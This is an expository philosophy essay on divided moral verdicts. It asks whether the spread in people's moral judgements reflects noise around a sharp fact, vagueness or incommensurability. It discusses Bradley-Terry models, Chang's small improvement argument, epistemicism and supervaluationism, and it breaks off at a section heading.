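# Divided Moral Verdicts: Noise, Vagueness or Incommensurability

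## Divided moral verdicts and how a noise model reads them

People often give graded verdicts on moral cases, meaning that they mark an act near the middle of a scale, say they are only fairly sure, change their answer a week later, or disagree with one another. The usual statistical treatment is a noise model, in which each answer reflects a hidden quantity plus random error. Applied to morality, the model implies that an exact fact settles which option is better, and that the spread of answers shows how unreliably people detect that fact. Philosophers have defended two rival explanations. One is that moral words such as "permissible" are vague, so that in some cases nothing settles whether they apply. The other is that some pairs of options can't be ranked, because neither is better and they are not equally good. On both explanations, a person can hesitate, or reverse their answer the next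 day, without having missed anything.

### Two hard cases

Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, starts from two judgements that most people share. Amputating someone's arm to save one other life is wrong, and amputating it to save a billion lives is permissible. Imagine a series of cases between these two, each with one more life at stake than the last. The verdict changes somewhere in the series, yet no single added life seems enough to change it. Philosophers call this a sorites series. Schoenfield suspects that most plausible moral theories leave some vagueness about what is permissible, except for a utilitarian theory that always requires the most pleasure and treats amounts of pleasure as exact. That theory would set an exact number of lives at which the amputation becomes permissible.

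The second case comes from an experiment in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), in which Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients, A or B, should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features: child dependents, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, chance of organ rejection, expected working hours, obesity, past drinking and past violent crimes. In the hardest comparisons, four features favoured A and the other four favoured B. For example, A might have two children and gain more years of life, while B might have waited longer and be less likely to reject the kidney.

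The amputation and kidney cases are difficult for different reasons. In the amputation case, a single quantity varies, the number of lives, and the difficulty is deciding at what number the verdict changes. In the kidney case, several considerations conflict, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. A noise model can still be applied to both because it needs only a comparison between two options, which are amputating and refraining in the first case and A and B in the second.

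### Forms of graded verdict

A middling rating is the most ambiguous form of divided verdict. Someone who rates amputation to save a thousand lives at 50, on a scale from "clearly wrong" to "clearly permissible", may be in doubt, may think that the act is a moderately serious wrong, or may think that the question has no answer and that the middle is the least misleading place to mark. Stated confidence measures doubt directly, and it can be high even when the rating is not extreme, since a judge can be 95% sure that an act is only slightly wrong.

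Researchers can detect reversals only by repeating a question. Keswani and colleagues gave each participant the same six comparisons twice in every session, over three to five sessions. They shuffled the order of the features and the sides on which the patients appeared so that participants would not recognise the repeated comparisons. People gave a different answer 6 to 20% of the time on average. A reversal need not be an error, because the person may have reconsidered and changed their mind for a reason. Keswani and colleagues distinguish this from fatigue or inattention.

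A split among people is the easiest form to misread. Suppose 62 of a hundred judges favour patient A. It may be that those 62 would always favour A and the other 38 would always favour B, or that each of the hundred wavers and picks A with a probability of 62%. Telling these populations apart takes a second poll of the same judges. Nobody in the first population would change sides, while about 47 people in the second would, since the chance that one person gives two different answers is 2 × 0.62 × 0.38. Members of the first population simply disagree. They may weigh children against waiting time differently or hold different beliefs about transplants, and each may be quite certain. Their 62–38 split doesn't suggest that any of them has trouble seeing a moral fact, or that the case is vague.

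The meaning of a probability can change even within a single set of calculations. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) fitted a model to each voter's answers and then merged the models into one. In a single voter's model, the probability of a ranking represents the researchers' confidence that the voter holds it, but in the merged model it represents the share of voters who hold it.

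### The likelihood

Let V(A) and V(B) be the hidden values of two options. The difference V(A) − V(B) is the value gap, and a positive parameter T, the temperature, governs how random the verdicts are. The most common noise model then gives the probability of a verdict for A as

P(A judged better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B)) / T)).

Statisticians call this curve logistic and the model Bradley-Terry. Machine learning researchers also call the model Boltzmann rationality. For a value gap of 1, the formula gives 88% at T = 0.5, 73% at T = 1 and 62% at T = 2. Other gaps give the following results.

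| Value gap | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 73% |

The word "temperature" comes from physics, where the same distribution describes how particles spread over energy levels. *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) derives the two limits. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one. As it rises without bound, the options' values stop affecting the choice and the probabilities return to their priors, which are equal for two options with no prior leaning. Many authors write the formula with the inverse, β = 1/T, and call β the rationality parameter. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as controlling where choice falls between completely random and always optimal.

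These names already imply an interpretation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that researchers training AI systems on human comparisons usually hold β fixed and treat it as the overall noisiness of the feedback. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each paid worker a separate β between −1 and 1 and calls it the worker's competency. A negative value means that the worker picks the worse item more often than the better one. Both treatments assume that the temperature measures a defect in the judge, though it could measure something else.

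The amputation case shows how much the model can absorb. Let V stand for the strength of the moral case for an act, so that amputating becomes permissible once its value reaches that of refraining. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value gap grows with the logarithm of the number of lives N and reaches zero at exactly 1,000 lives. The formula then becomes

P(amputating judged permissible) = N^k / (N^k + 1000^k),

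where k is the rate at which the gap grows, divided by T. With k = 1, 9% of verdicts permit the amputation at 100 lives, 50% at 1,000 and 91% at 10,000. Doubling the temperature halves k and flattens the curve, to 24%, 50% and 76%. The verdicts change gradually in both versions, and in both the threshold stays at exactly 1,000 lives. A smooth curve of answers is therefore no evidence against a sharp moral fact. It is no evidence for one either, because the smoothness would look the same if "permissible" had no exact boundary and people simply grew readier to apply it.

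### Why verdicts fix only a ratio

Along each diagonal of the table the same percentage comes back: a gap of 0.5 at T = 0.5, a gap of 1 at T = 1 and a gap of 2 at T = 2 all give 73%. The reason is that the value gap and the temperature enter the formula only as a quotient. Taking the logarithm of the odds makes this plain:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (V(A) − V(B)) / T.

Multiplying every value and the temperature by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged, so no amount of choice data can determine which version is right. Pitis (2026) writes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that choice data identify only the product of inverse temperature and reward scale, and that any claim about the "right" temperature is "vacuous without fixing the reward scale."

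Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) treats value as a weighted sum of features and requires the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. Suppose a fit to someone's kidney verdicts yields coefficients of 1.2 for years of life gained and 0.8 for years of waiting, with both features on comparable scales. The coefficients add up to 2, so the temperature is 1/2 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The convention works only if the comparisons vary the features independently enough to determine each coefficient. The temperature is also meaningful only relative to the convention, since the same verdicts would have a temperature of 5 if the weights summed to ten.

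The change of scale preserves the sign of a gap and the ratio of one gap to another. Two judges' temperatures are comparable if both judges respond to the same values. In that case, if the log-odds on the same pair are 2 for the first judge and 1 for the second, the second judge's temperature is twice the first's. Without that assumption, the second judge may be just as steady but see less difference between the patients.

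The ambiguity deepens if the temperature can differ between pairs of options. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are "hard because close", where the options have nearly equal value, from those that are "hard because hidden", where the difference is large but takes effortful attention to notice. Either can produce a split near 50–50. Xing shows mathematically that, even if judges have no bias towards either side, an assignment of values can fit the data perfectly, given a suitable attention level for each pair, as long as it puts the majority's favourite ahead in each pair and gives two options equal value exactly when verdicts on them split evenly. For example, a verdict rate of 62% has log-odds of 0.5, which can come from a value gap of 1 with an inverse temperature of 0.5 or a gap of 0.1 with an inverse temperature of 5.

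A single temperature for all pairs is a stronger hypothesis, and data can refute it because it requires log-odds to add up. If people favour patient A over B in 73% of verdicts and B over C in 73%, they must favour A over C in 88%. Xing shows that fitting the model when this rule fails can produce the wrong ranking. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and people favour A over B in 60% of verdicts, A over C in 60% and B over C in 88%. The majority favours the higher-valued option in every pair, but the best single-temperature fit ranks B above A because B's large majority over C raises B's estimated value. Xing also tested votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between the answers of two chatbots, and found departures from the adding-up rule too large for sampling error. Uneven attention would explain such departures, but so would the lack of a single scale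 of value behind the votes.

### From sensations to choices to moral verdicts

The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced the basic idea in 1927. From psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, he took the idea that each stimulus produces a fluctuating impression on a continuum. A person comparing two items reports whichever impression happens to be stronger. Thurstone gave the fluctuations a normal distribution, or bell curve. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce instead started from choice itself, and derived the exponential form from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what other options are available.

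Pitis explains why that axiom is so strong. Suppose that the odds between two options depend only on their value gap. With three options, the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C must equal the odds of A against C. The function ψ that turns gaps into odds must therefore satisfy ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing functions that do so are exponentials. With only two options, any increasing function of the gap meets the requirement. A verdict between two kidney patients thus gives no principled reason to prefer the logistic curve to Thurstone's normal one. The choice of curve matters little in practice, since both have a similar S-shape, but the lack of a constraint also means that the axiom does not support the existence of V in such cases.

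The early applications to moral data both drew on the Moral Machine, a website where millions of visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted Thurstone's version to about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, and set the scale by giving every option's random value a variance of one half. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used the logistic version and gave each respondent weights on features such as youth, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. They included no temperature, which amounts to setting T = 1, so a very consistent respondent gets large weights.

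Kim and colleagues also let the weights vary from person to person around a group average. After training on eight decisions from each respondent, their model predicted five further decisions more accurately than versions that gave everyone the same weights. This shows that some of the variation in split verdicts that a cruder model would record as noise was stable difference between people. In 22,451 judgements from the United States, respondents also took longer over dilemmas when the model's probability was near 50%. Kim and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the respondent is nearly indifferent between the two outcomes. But a respondent who found the outcomes impossible to rank would presumably be slow as well, so the response times fit the noise model without favouring it over its rivals.

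Applying the formula to verdicts instead of choices changes what V is. When someone picks tea over coffee on six mornings in ten, V describes what that person wants. Consistent choices are strong evidence that such a V exists, because V only summarises those choices. When someone judges that patient A should have the kidney, and the modeller takes V to be a moral fact, consistent verdicts show only that the judge is consistent. If a whole population shared a prejudice, its verdicts would fit the formula closely at a low temperature, but the fitted V would be wrong.

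What disagreement means also depends on whether V is a want or a moral fact. Two people who want different things each have their own V, and neither is in error. A moral fact is usually supposed to be the same for everyone, so if two people disagree about it, at least one of them is mistaken. Noothigattu and colleagues deliberately avoid this consequence. They regard the lack of agreed ground-truth principles as the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions, and they offer the aggregate of people's opinions as a substitute. They also report a suggestion from earlier work by Conitzer and colleagues that aggregation may cancel out individuals' moral mistakes, which makes sense only if there is something to be mistaken about. Xing's V lies between a want and a moral fact. It is the evaluation that a person would reach by the intended standard after taking in all the relevant information.

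Independent measurement solves these problems for physical magnitudes. If someone judges which of two weights is heavier, an experimenter can put both on a balance, read off the gap in grams, and express the temperature in grams as well. The balance shows that there is a fact about which is heavier and fixes the scale. No one has such an instrument for moral verdicts, so the value gap and the temperature must both be estimated from the verdicts, and any evidence that a value gap exists must come from them too.

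### The small improvement argument

The formula contains a further assumption that no fitting procedure tests. V(A) and V(B) are numbers, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. A noise model therefore assumes that of any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls the corresponding claim about comparable options the Trichotomy Thesis. The best-known challenge to this assumption is the small improvement argument, which Chang (2002) puts in a general form in *The Possibility of Parity*. The argument starts with two options, A and B, and a slightly improved version of A, called A+.

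1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

A and B are therefore not equally good. If they were, anything better than A, including A+, would also be better than B, which contradicts the third premise. So A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

In the kidney case, let A+ be patient A with the prospect of one extra week of life after the transplant. The extra week plainly makes A+ a slightly stronger candidate than A, but a judge who cannot place A above B or B above A will rarely find that it decides between A+ and B. Chang's example compares a career in corporate law with one in philosophy, and the improvement is an extra $1,000 in salary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a version of the argument, applied to preferences, to Luce, who published it in 1958 and credited it to Howard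 Raiffa. Luce published his choice axiom a year later.

A noise model can easily explain the third premise. If A and B are exactly equal and the extra week adds 0.1 to A's value, then at T = 1 the share of verdicts for A+ over B rises from 50% to 52.5%, and nobody would notice the change. But the gap between A+ and A is also 0.1, so the same formula predicts that people would choose A+ over A only 52.5% of the time. Nearly everyone would see at once that A+ is stronger, because the two candidates differ only in the extra week. A defender of the model can reply that errors shrink when options differ in a single feature. That is plausible, but it makes the temperature a property of the pair, and Xing's result then implies that the verdicts no longer determine the sizes of the value gaps.

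The three views answer the argument as follows.

On the sharp-fact view, either one option is better or the two are exactly equal, and people just cannot tell which. The first or the third premise is therefore false.

On the vagueness view, the first and third premises are not definitely true, because "better than" is vague and A and B are a borderline case of it.

**Incommensurability.** All the premises are true and the conclusion follows.

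A term such as "bald" is vague when it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Schoenfield uses "borderline case" neutrally, so even people who believe in a hidden exact boundary can accept that such cases exist. Those who deny a hidden boundary disagree about the source of the vagueness. Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, attributes it to moral language, while Schoenfield argues that anyone who thinks moral facts are independent of how people think and speak must attribute it to the moral facts themselves. Vagueness in comparisons weakens the small improvement argument. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument cannot show whether options have no ranking or an indeterminate one. Elson defends the view that when options seem to have no ranking, vagueness makes their ranking indeterminate.

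Those who accept the conclusion disagree about what it means. Two options are incomparable when neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds between them. Chang thinks the argument does not establish incomparability, because there may be a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". Two options related in this fourth way, which she calls parity, are still comparable. Mozart and Michelangelo may be on a par in creativity, since neither was more creative and it would be odd to call them exactly equal, yet comparing them makes sense. The word "incommensurable" is looser and covers both incomparable options and options on a par, though Chang (2013) remarks in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers have used it for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". If A and B are incommensurable in either way, no pair of numbers V(A) and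 V(B) can represent how they compare, so the value gap in the formula refers to nothing.

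## The view that there is a sharp moral fact and judges see it imperfectly

Anyone who wants to keep the value gap in the noise model has to resist the small improvement argument. The simplest way is to insist that there is an exact fact that people fail to see. Defenders of this view disagree about whether anyone could discover it. Some think more information, time or skill would reduce our ignorance, while others think no human effort could remove it.

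The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates the difference with a boy who may or may not be obese. His mother can't tell by looking, so she calculates his body mass index and then tries a weight-for-height chart. Each method settles some cases that the previous one left open. The boy is a relative borderline case if some further method would settle the question, and an absolute one if no possible method would. Most doubtful cases are relative. For example, detectives could not tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder until they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints.

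### Ordinary ignorance

Some of the hesitation over the kidney patients surely comes from ignorance or haste. A judge may not know how much harm a rejected transplant does, or may have spent only a few seconds considering eight features. Better information and more time would help, and the average of many independent verdicts would usually be more accurate than a single one.

In *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, the economist Robin Hanson applies this explanation to intransitive moral intuitions, which seem to threaten the noise model. The philosopher Larry Temkin holds that moral intuitions are often intransitive, with people judging A better than B, B better than C, and yet C better than A. Three numbers cannot be ordered in such a cycle, so if moral truth were cyclical, V could not exist. Hanson compares moral perception to watching the sky. If one person in a million wrongly reports an alien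 spaceship and one in a billion really sees one, the real sightings raise reports by only 0.1%, and nobody would notice. Moral beliefs vary with culture, the moment and the wording of the question, so moral perception must be very noisy too. Noise alone would produce some cycles. Since most intuitions are transitive, Hanson concludes that error is the best explanation of the few that are not.

The noise model predicts how often verdicts will be cyclical. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. A judge who compares each pair once gives cyclical verdicts about 13% of the time at temperature T = 1, and about 3% of the time at T = 0.5. Hanson believes the actual rate would fit the error rates people report for themselves, after a correction for overconfidence. He cites no study, and a reader of the post asked for one. Repeating the questions would test the single-temperature model.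 Under that model, a judge who answers inconsistently on 20% of repeats for each of A against B and B against C should produce cycles about 2.5% of the time. A much higher rate would count against the model.

Even a good fit would not rule out a rival explanation. Hanson quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks that for many comparisons "there simply isn't a right answer." A judge who has no ranking of three options and picks at random will produce cycles 25% of the time, as will a judge facing three exactly equal options. Hanson's premise is also awkward for the sharp-fact view, because if moral perception is too noisy to reveal fine detail, it is also too noisy to reveal that morality has an exact threshold.

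### Chang's case against ignorance

In *Hard Choices*, Chang accepts that people facing hard choices are usually ignorant of something, but denies that this is what makes the choices hard. Her first argument describes a diner choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie purely by which tastes better to them at that moment. The diner's own judgement settles the matter, give or take a margin of error. They taste both and find neither tastier. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier than it was, but still not tastier than the sorbet, so the sorbet and the plain pie were not equally tasty either. In case the improvement falls within the margin of error, Chang adds a second dollop and a pinch of cinnamon. The diner has all the information needed, but the comparison is still hard. Chang thinks the same can happen in a choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache.

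Chang also argues that decisions do not require knowledge, only enough confidence given what is at stake. Someone on the way to work can be practically certain that they switched off the kitchen lights, but would need far more confidence that they had not left a baby in a closed car. In the same way, she argues, people can be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that the two are not equally good.

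Much of Chang's dessert case depends on how wide the diner's margin of error is. The diner can compare two pies with precision because they differ only in the topping. Comparing pie with sorbet means weighing warmth and sweetness against cold and tartness, so the margin could be much wider. The diner might therefore miss an improvement to the pie when comparing it with the sorbet, even if the same improvement is obvious between two pies. Chang would need an improvement larger than the wider margin, but one that large might well make the pie tastier than the sorbet.

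The step from desserts to kidneys is also questionable, because nobody is the authority on which patient has the stronger claim if that is a fact independent of opinion. Practical certainty doesn't guarantee truth either. Many people feel certain that a single hair can't make the difference between bald and not bald, and some philosophers think they are wrong.

Still, Chang's example makes it hard to believe that all hesitation comes from missing information, since the diner seems to have nothing more to find out. Anyone who thinks that one dessert is tastier, or that the two are exactly equal, has to explain why the diner can't tell.

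### Epistemicism and margins for error

Epistemicists hold that vague words have exact boundaries that people cannot know. Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, describes the more usual picture, in which a vague concept is like a shadow with a real band of half-shade around it. Epistemicists think the shadow has an exact edge, which observers see imperfectly.

The most influential version comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, explains it with the example of a person who is borderline happy. The person's statement "I am happy" is either true or false, but human beings cannot know which without help. Williamson allows that a being with far greater cognitive powers might know, in which case people could learn the answer by asking it.

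Williamson attributes the ignorance to a margin for error. Suppose a man looks at a tree and correctly guesses that it is exactly 20 metres tall. He does not know this, because he would have made the same guess about a tree of 19.9 metres and been wrong. On Williamson's account, a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong in this way.

Errors about baldness must have a different source, since people can count hairs. In an example that Schoenfield quotes from Williamson, someone says correctly that being bald is having fewer than 3,832 hairs on one's scalp. The meaning of "bald" depends on how a community uses the word, and that usage could easily have been slightly different. The word might then have meant having fewer than 3,831 hairs, and the speaker would have uttered the same sentence and been wrong. The speaker was therefore right by luck and does not know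 where the boundary lies. Epistemicists use the term "semantic plasticity" for this sensitivity of meaning to small changes in usage.

The same problem is more serious for a moral threshold. If the amputation becomes permissible at exactly 1,000 lives, that is plausibly a necessary truth, so there is no similar situation in which the threshold is 1,001. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that Williamson's case for margins of error fails where the relevant value is the same in all similar situations. Epistemicists hold that the meaning of "permissible" varies instead, since the word might easily have referred to a property with a threshold of 1,001.

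Statistics on usage would not reveal the boundary. Williamson thinks that meaning depends on use but that no algorithm derives meaning from use: "Truth conditions cannot be reduced to statistics for assent and dissent." An epistemicist therefore need not accept that the true boundary lies where verdicts split 50–50, which is where the noise model's amputation formula placed the threshold by assumption.

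Other philosophers doubt Williamson's explanation. In *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, Magidor and Kearns describe beliefs that violate his requirement but still amount to knowledge. They add that the requirement, even if correct, would not show that boundaries are unknowable. Roy Sorensen, another leading epistemicist, proposes instead that borderline truths are unknowable because nothing in the world makes them true. Sorensen also criticised Williamson's margins for error, and Williamson replied in *Knowledge within the Margin for Error* (2007) that the criticism concerned the wrong principle. Epistemicists therefore agree that the boundaries exist but not on why nobody can find them. This is a weakness, because without an explanation they can say little about why competent speakers can't locate a boundary that their own usage created.

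In a recent variant of this view, Watson (2026) argues in *Vagueness* that every borderline statement is true or false, but that the true ones are scattered irregularly among the false ones, with no single boundary between them. For the amputation, this could mean that 990 lives are enough, 991 are not, and 992 are. This pattern is easier to accept for "bald" than for "permissible", since saving one more life should not turn a permissible amputation into a wrong one. It would also conflict with any noise model in which the value gap grows steadily with the number of lives.

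### Exact boundaries for moral words

Hawthorne defends epistemicism about moral words partly by showing that its least attractive consequence, that there are moral truths nobody is in a position to know, follows from ordinary logic. He borrows a case from Schoenfield in which a father, Darryl, watches his two-year-old daughter in a park. Darryl may look away for one second but not for five minutes. If adding one second never made looking away impermissible, five minutes would be permissible too. So there is a number n such that he may look away for n seconds but not for n + 1, and nobody is in a position to know what n is. Anyone who accepts the premises but wants to avoid the conclusion must give up a standard rule of inference, as intuitionist logicians do.

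Supervaluationists, who count a vague sentence as true if it is true on every sharpening, also accept the derivation's conclusion that some number marks the boundary, because every sharpening puts the boundary somewhere. But they deny that any particular number is the right one, and the derivation does not show that they are wrong. Hawthorne has shown that unknowable moral truths are not a special problem for epistemicists, but a noise model still requires one particular number to be right.

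Some philosophers object that unknowable moral truths would be useless. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, doubts that anyone could know exactly how many cents a person who has promised to be punctual must be willing to spend on a taxi. If moral facts must be able to guide action, an unknowable minimum looks suspect. Cristian Constantinescu argues similarly that a moral reason must be something the agent could come to know by reasoning better. Hawthorne replies that people can act on a possibility without knowing that it is true. Darryl can think it fairly likely that 30 seconds is too long, and look back sooner. But once he knows that the case is borderline, it makes little sense for him to deliberate at length in the hope of finding the answer.

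Constantinescu also objects that a difference of a nanosecond can't justify praising one father and blaming another. Hawthorne answers that the two deserve fairly similar reactions, because neither the father who only just stays within the limit nor the one who only just exceeds it knows whether he is acting wrongly. Hawthorne is also attracted to the idea that the underlying moral quantities, such as how much admiration someone deserves, change smoothly even where a word abruptly starts or stops applying. Someone who gradually renovates a kitchen until it is fantastic has no reason to feel suddenly prouder at the exact moment it becomes fantastic.

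The amputation formula has the same structure. At 999 lives the value gap is just below zero and the amputation is wrong, while at 1,000 it is permissible. With k = 1, the predicted share of verdicts in favour differs by only about 0.025 percentage points between the two, so an exact threshold need not produce a large change in verdicts.

### Schoenfield's objection

Schoenfield argues that epistemicists cannot account for moral vagueness if moral realism is true. She takes realism to mean that moral truths are necessary and belong to the basic structure of the world, however people think or talk about them. In her example, Cheryl and her partner agonise over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. An anthropologist brings them detailed surveys of how their community uses the word "permissible". The couple, who are experts in the philosophy of language, analyse the data overnight,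 work out that the word applies to the abortion, and stop worrying. If small differences in usage fix what the word refers to, their method seems to be a good one. It would be fine for "bald", since nobody agonises over borderline baldness, but it is a bizarre way to settle a moral question.

Schoenfield finds the alternatives to Williamson's explanation no better. Sorensen's relies on the idea that people know contingent facts through causal contact with whatever makes them true, but realists never supposed that anyone learns moral truths that way. Magidor and Kearns have expressed some sympathy for the idea that something like a lottery gives each vague word one of its candidate meanings. Schoenfield asks why the outcome of a lottery should motivate anyone not to have an abortion.

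Hawthorne replies that the surveys could not answer Cheryl's question. On Williamson's view, people cannot trace how meaning depends on usage, so the couple could have all the data and still not know the answer. Even if they knew which property a word refers to, they might not know which acts have that property. Hawthorne allows that a being who knew every physical detail, and exactly how those details fix reference, could tell Cheryl whether the abortion is permissible. He sees nothing absurd in her taking its word. Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, also rejects the assumption that linguistic data can settle which acts a word covers.

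These replies answer the story of the anthropologist, but a more modest worry remains. If "permissible" could easily have referred to a slightly different property, it is unclear why the property it actually refers to matters more than the similar ones. Cheryl's question would have an exact answer, but that answer would hardly be worth worrying about. Hawthorne has considerable sympathy for the suggestion that epistemicists should attach less significance to whether such words apply.

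A realist can avoid the worry by supposing that one property stands out so clearly that "permissible" would still refer to it if usage changed slightly. Hawthorne compares this to consciousness. People may be unable to tell whether certain creatures are conscious even though there is a definite fact. Judges would then be ignorant of the moral threshold in the way that someone judging a rod by eye is ignorant of its length to the nearest nanometre. Hawthorne, following Williamson's definition, would not call this ignorance vagueness. Schoenfield agrees, and compares it to not knowing how many stars there are, but she grants that it is compatible with realism.

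A noise model requires only that there be an exact moral fact, not that judges' ignorance of it count as vagueness. The sharp-fact view could therefore be true even if Schoenfield's argument defeats epistemicism about moral words. Judges would then be ignorant of the fact in the ordinary sense, though they might still be unable to learn it.

### Unknown rankings mistaken for missing ones

In 2018 the philosophers Flanigan and Halstead applied epistemicism to the small improvement argument. They concluded that people who find two options incomparable think there is no ranking when they just don't know it. If one of two carrots is locked in a safe, nobody can tell which is longer, but their lengths are still comparable. Flanigan and Halstead think hard comparisons are similar, except that nobody can ever find out how the options rank.

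Suppose kidney patient B's claim exceeds A's by 0.3, and an extra week of life adds 0.1 to A's. B's claim is still stronger after the improvement. A judge who can't detect gaps of this size will say that A's original claim is neither stronger nor weaker than B's, and that A's improved claim is still not stronger. The judge is right about the improved claim, but the original claim is in fact weaker than B's, so the small improvement argument has a false premise.

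Epistemicism on its own does not guarantee a ranking. The philosopher John Broome has pointed out that there could be a band of incomparable options with exact but unknowable edges. Flanigan and Halstead argue against such a band using the example of a painter, Francis, and a musician, Kate. If some version of Francis is exactly as creative as Kate, then every more creative version is more creative than Kate and every less creative version is less creative than her, so none are incomparable. A band can therefore exist only if no version of Francis is exactly as creative as Kate. People should then be able to rule out equality in all such cases, and Flanigan and Halstead think they can't. Chang thinks they sometimes can, with practical certainty. Much of the disagreement is about whether that confidence is justified.

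Flanigan and Halstead also argue from the word "creative" itself. If it has an exact boundary, a singer might fall just inside it and another musician just outside. Anyone who is creative is more creative than anyone who is not, so the singer is more creative, however hard the comparison seems. There would be such rankings throughout the supposed band, and also in cases that Chang would describe as parity. Flanigan and Halstead acknowledge that this principle may have exceptions. On a theory by Johan Gustafsson, some lives are neither good, bad nor neutral, and a good life need not be better than one of these. A believer in incommensurability could also question the principle for words such as "creative", which people can satisfy in very different ways.

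The same paper claims that epistemicism also has an advantage in cases where it is unclear whether a comparison is hard. Imagine that Francis keeps painting better frescoes. At first nobody can say whether he is more creative than Kate, and eventually he plainly is, but no particular fresco seems to end the difficulty. If parity explains the hard cases, some fresco takes Francis from being on a par with Kate to being more creative. In Broome's early supervaluationist account, some fresco makes it true that he is more creative, when before it was neither true nor false. Both theories avoid an exact boundary between better and worse but introduce exact boundaries around the hard cases, which are just as difficult to find. If Chang and Broome answer that the new boundaries are unknowable, it is hard to see why they should not have said so about the original one. An epistemicist explains all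 of these cases by ignorance. In the hard cases, people do not know whether Francis is more creative, and near the edge of those cases they do not know whether they could know.

This advantage may not last, because supervaluationists have developed theories of such cases in the wider literature on vagueness, though as of 2018 nobody had applied them to comparability. Wright, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regards borderline cases of "borderline case" as an illusion. Flanigan and Halstead's conclusion also depends on two assumptions they do not defend: that every hard comparison is a borderline case of a vague word, and that epistemicism is true.

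### Hesitation that no inquiry could remove

A judge's persistent hesitation does not by itself show that there is no moral fact. If a judge knows everything relevant about two patients, understands the question, has thought about it for a week and still can't rank them, it follows that there is no ranking only if a well-informed, competent judge would be able to detect one. Epistemicists reject that assumption, and their view is coherent even if it is hard to believe. Anyone who infers that there is no ranking therefore needs a separate argument that moral facts must be knowable. That argument would have to reject a platitude or part of standard logic, because in Darryl's case a few platitudes and standard logic entail that there is an unknowable moral truth.

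Persistent hesitation is not evidence for a hidden fact. Suppose that judges reverse themselves on 20% of repeated comparisons between patients who need a kidney, and that better medical information and a week to think reduce this to 5%. The drop would suggest that most of the original hesitation came from ordinary ignorance. The remaining reversals might disappear with more time, or they might persist because the ranking is unknowable or because there isn't one.

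## The view that moral terms or moral facts are vague

Anyone who thinks there is no exact number of lives at which the amputation becomes permissible still has to explain why one life is clearly too few and a billion are clearly enough. The best-known explanation is supervaluationism, which Kit Fine set out in 1975. Supervaluationists hold that a vague word has many exact candidate meanings, called sharpenings. Each sharpening of "permissible" draws a precise line somewhere in the doubtful range and leaves the clear cases unchanged.

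### Truth on every sharpening

Suppose, for illustration, that the sharpenings of "permissible" put the threshold for amputation anywhere from 200 to 5,000 lives. Amputating to save 50 lives is then determinately wrong, since it is wrong on every sharpening, and amputating to save 10,000 is determinately permissible for the same kind of reason. Amputating to save 1,000 is a borderline case because it is permissible if the threshold is 700 and wrong if it is 3,000, and both thresholds are admissible. Neither "it is permissible" nor "it is wrong" is determinately true in that case.

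The sentence "some number of lives is the first that is enough" is true on every sharpening and therefore determinately true. That number is 200 on one sharpening, 201 on another, and so on up to 5,000, so no number is determinately the first. The opposite claim, that one more life never makes the difference, is false on every sharpening, which blocks the argument that would extend the verdict on one life, step by step, to a billion. People find the opposite claim tempting because there is no number at which the verdict determinately changes.

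An epistemicist believes in one right number, but a supervaluationist thinks that no number is determinately the right one, so even an all-knowing being could not name it. The main drawback of supervaluationism is the oddity that a statement about "some number" can be true when no number determinately makes it true. Wen avoids this oddity by denying that a borderline act must be either permissible or not permissible, but this requires giving up a standard law of logic.

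Sharpenings also show that vagueness does not excuse every combination of verdicts. On every sharpening, if saving 900 lives is enough to permit the amputation, then so is saving 950. Suppose a judge permits it at 900 lives and forbids it at 950. Each verdict is true on some sharpening, but no sharpening makes both true, so the judge has made a mistake somewhere even though both cases are borderline.

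### Vagueness in the world or in words

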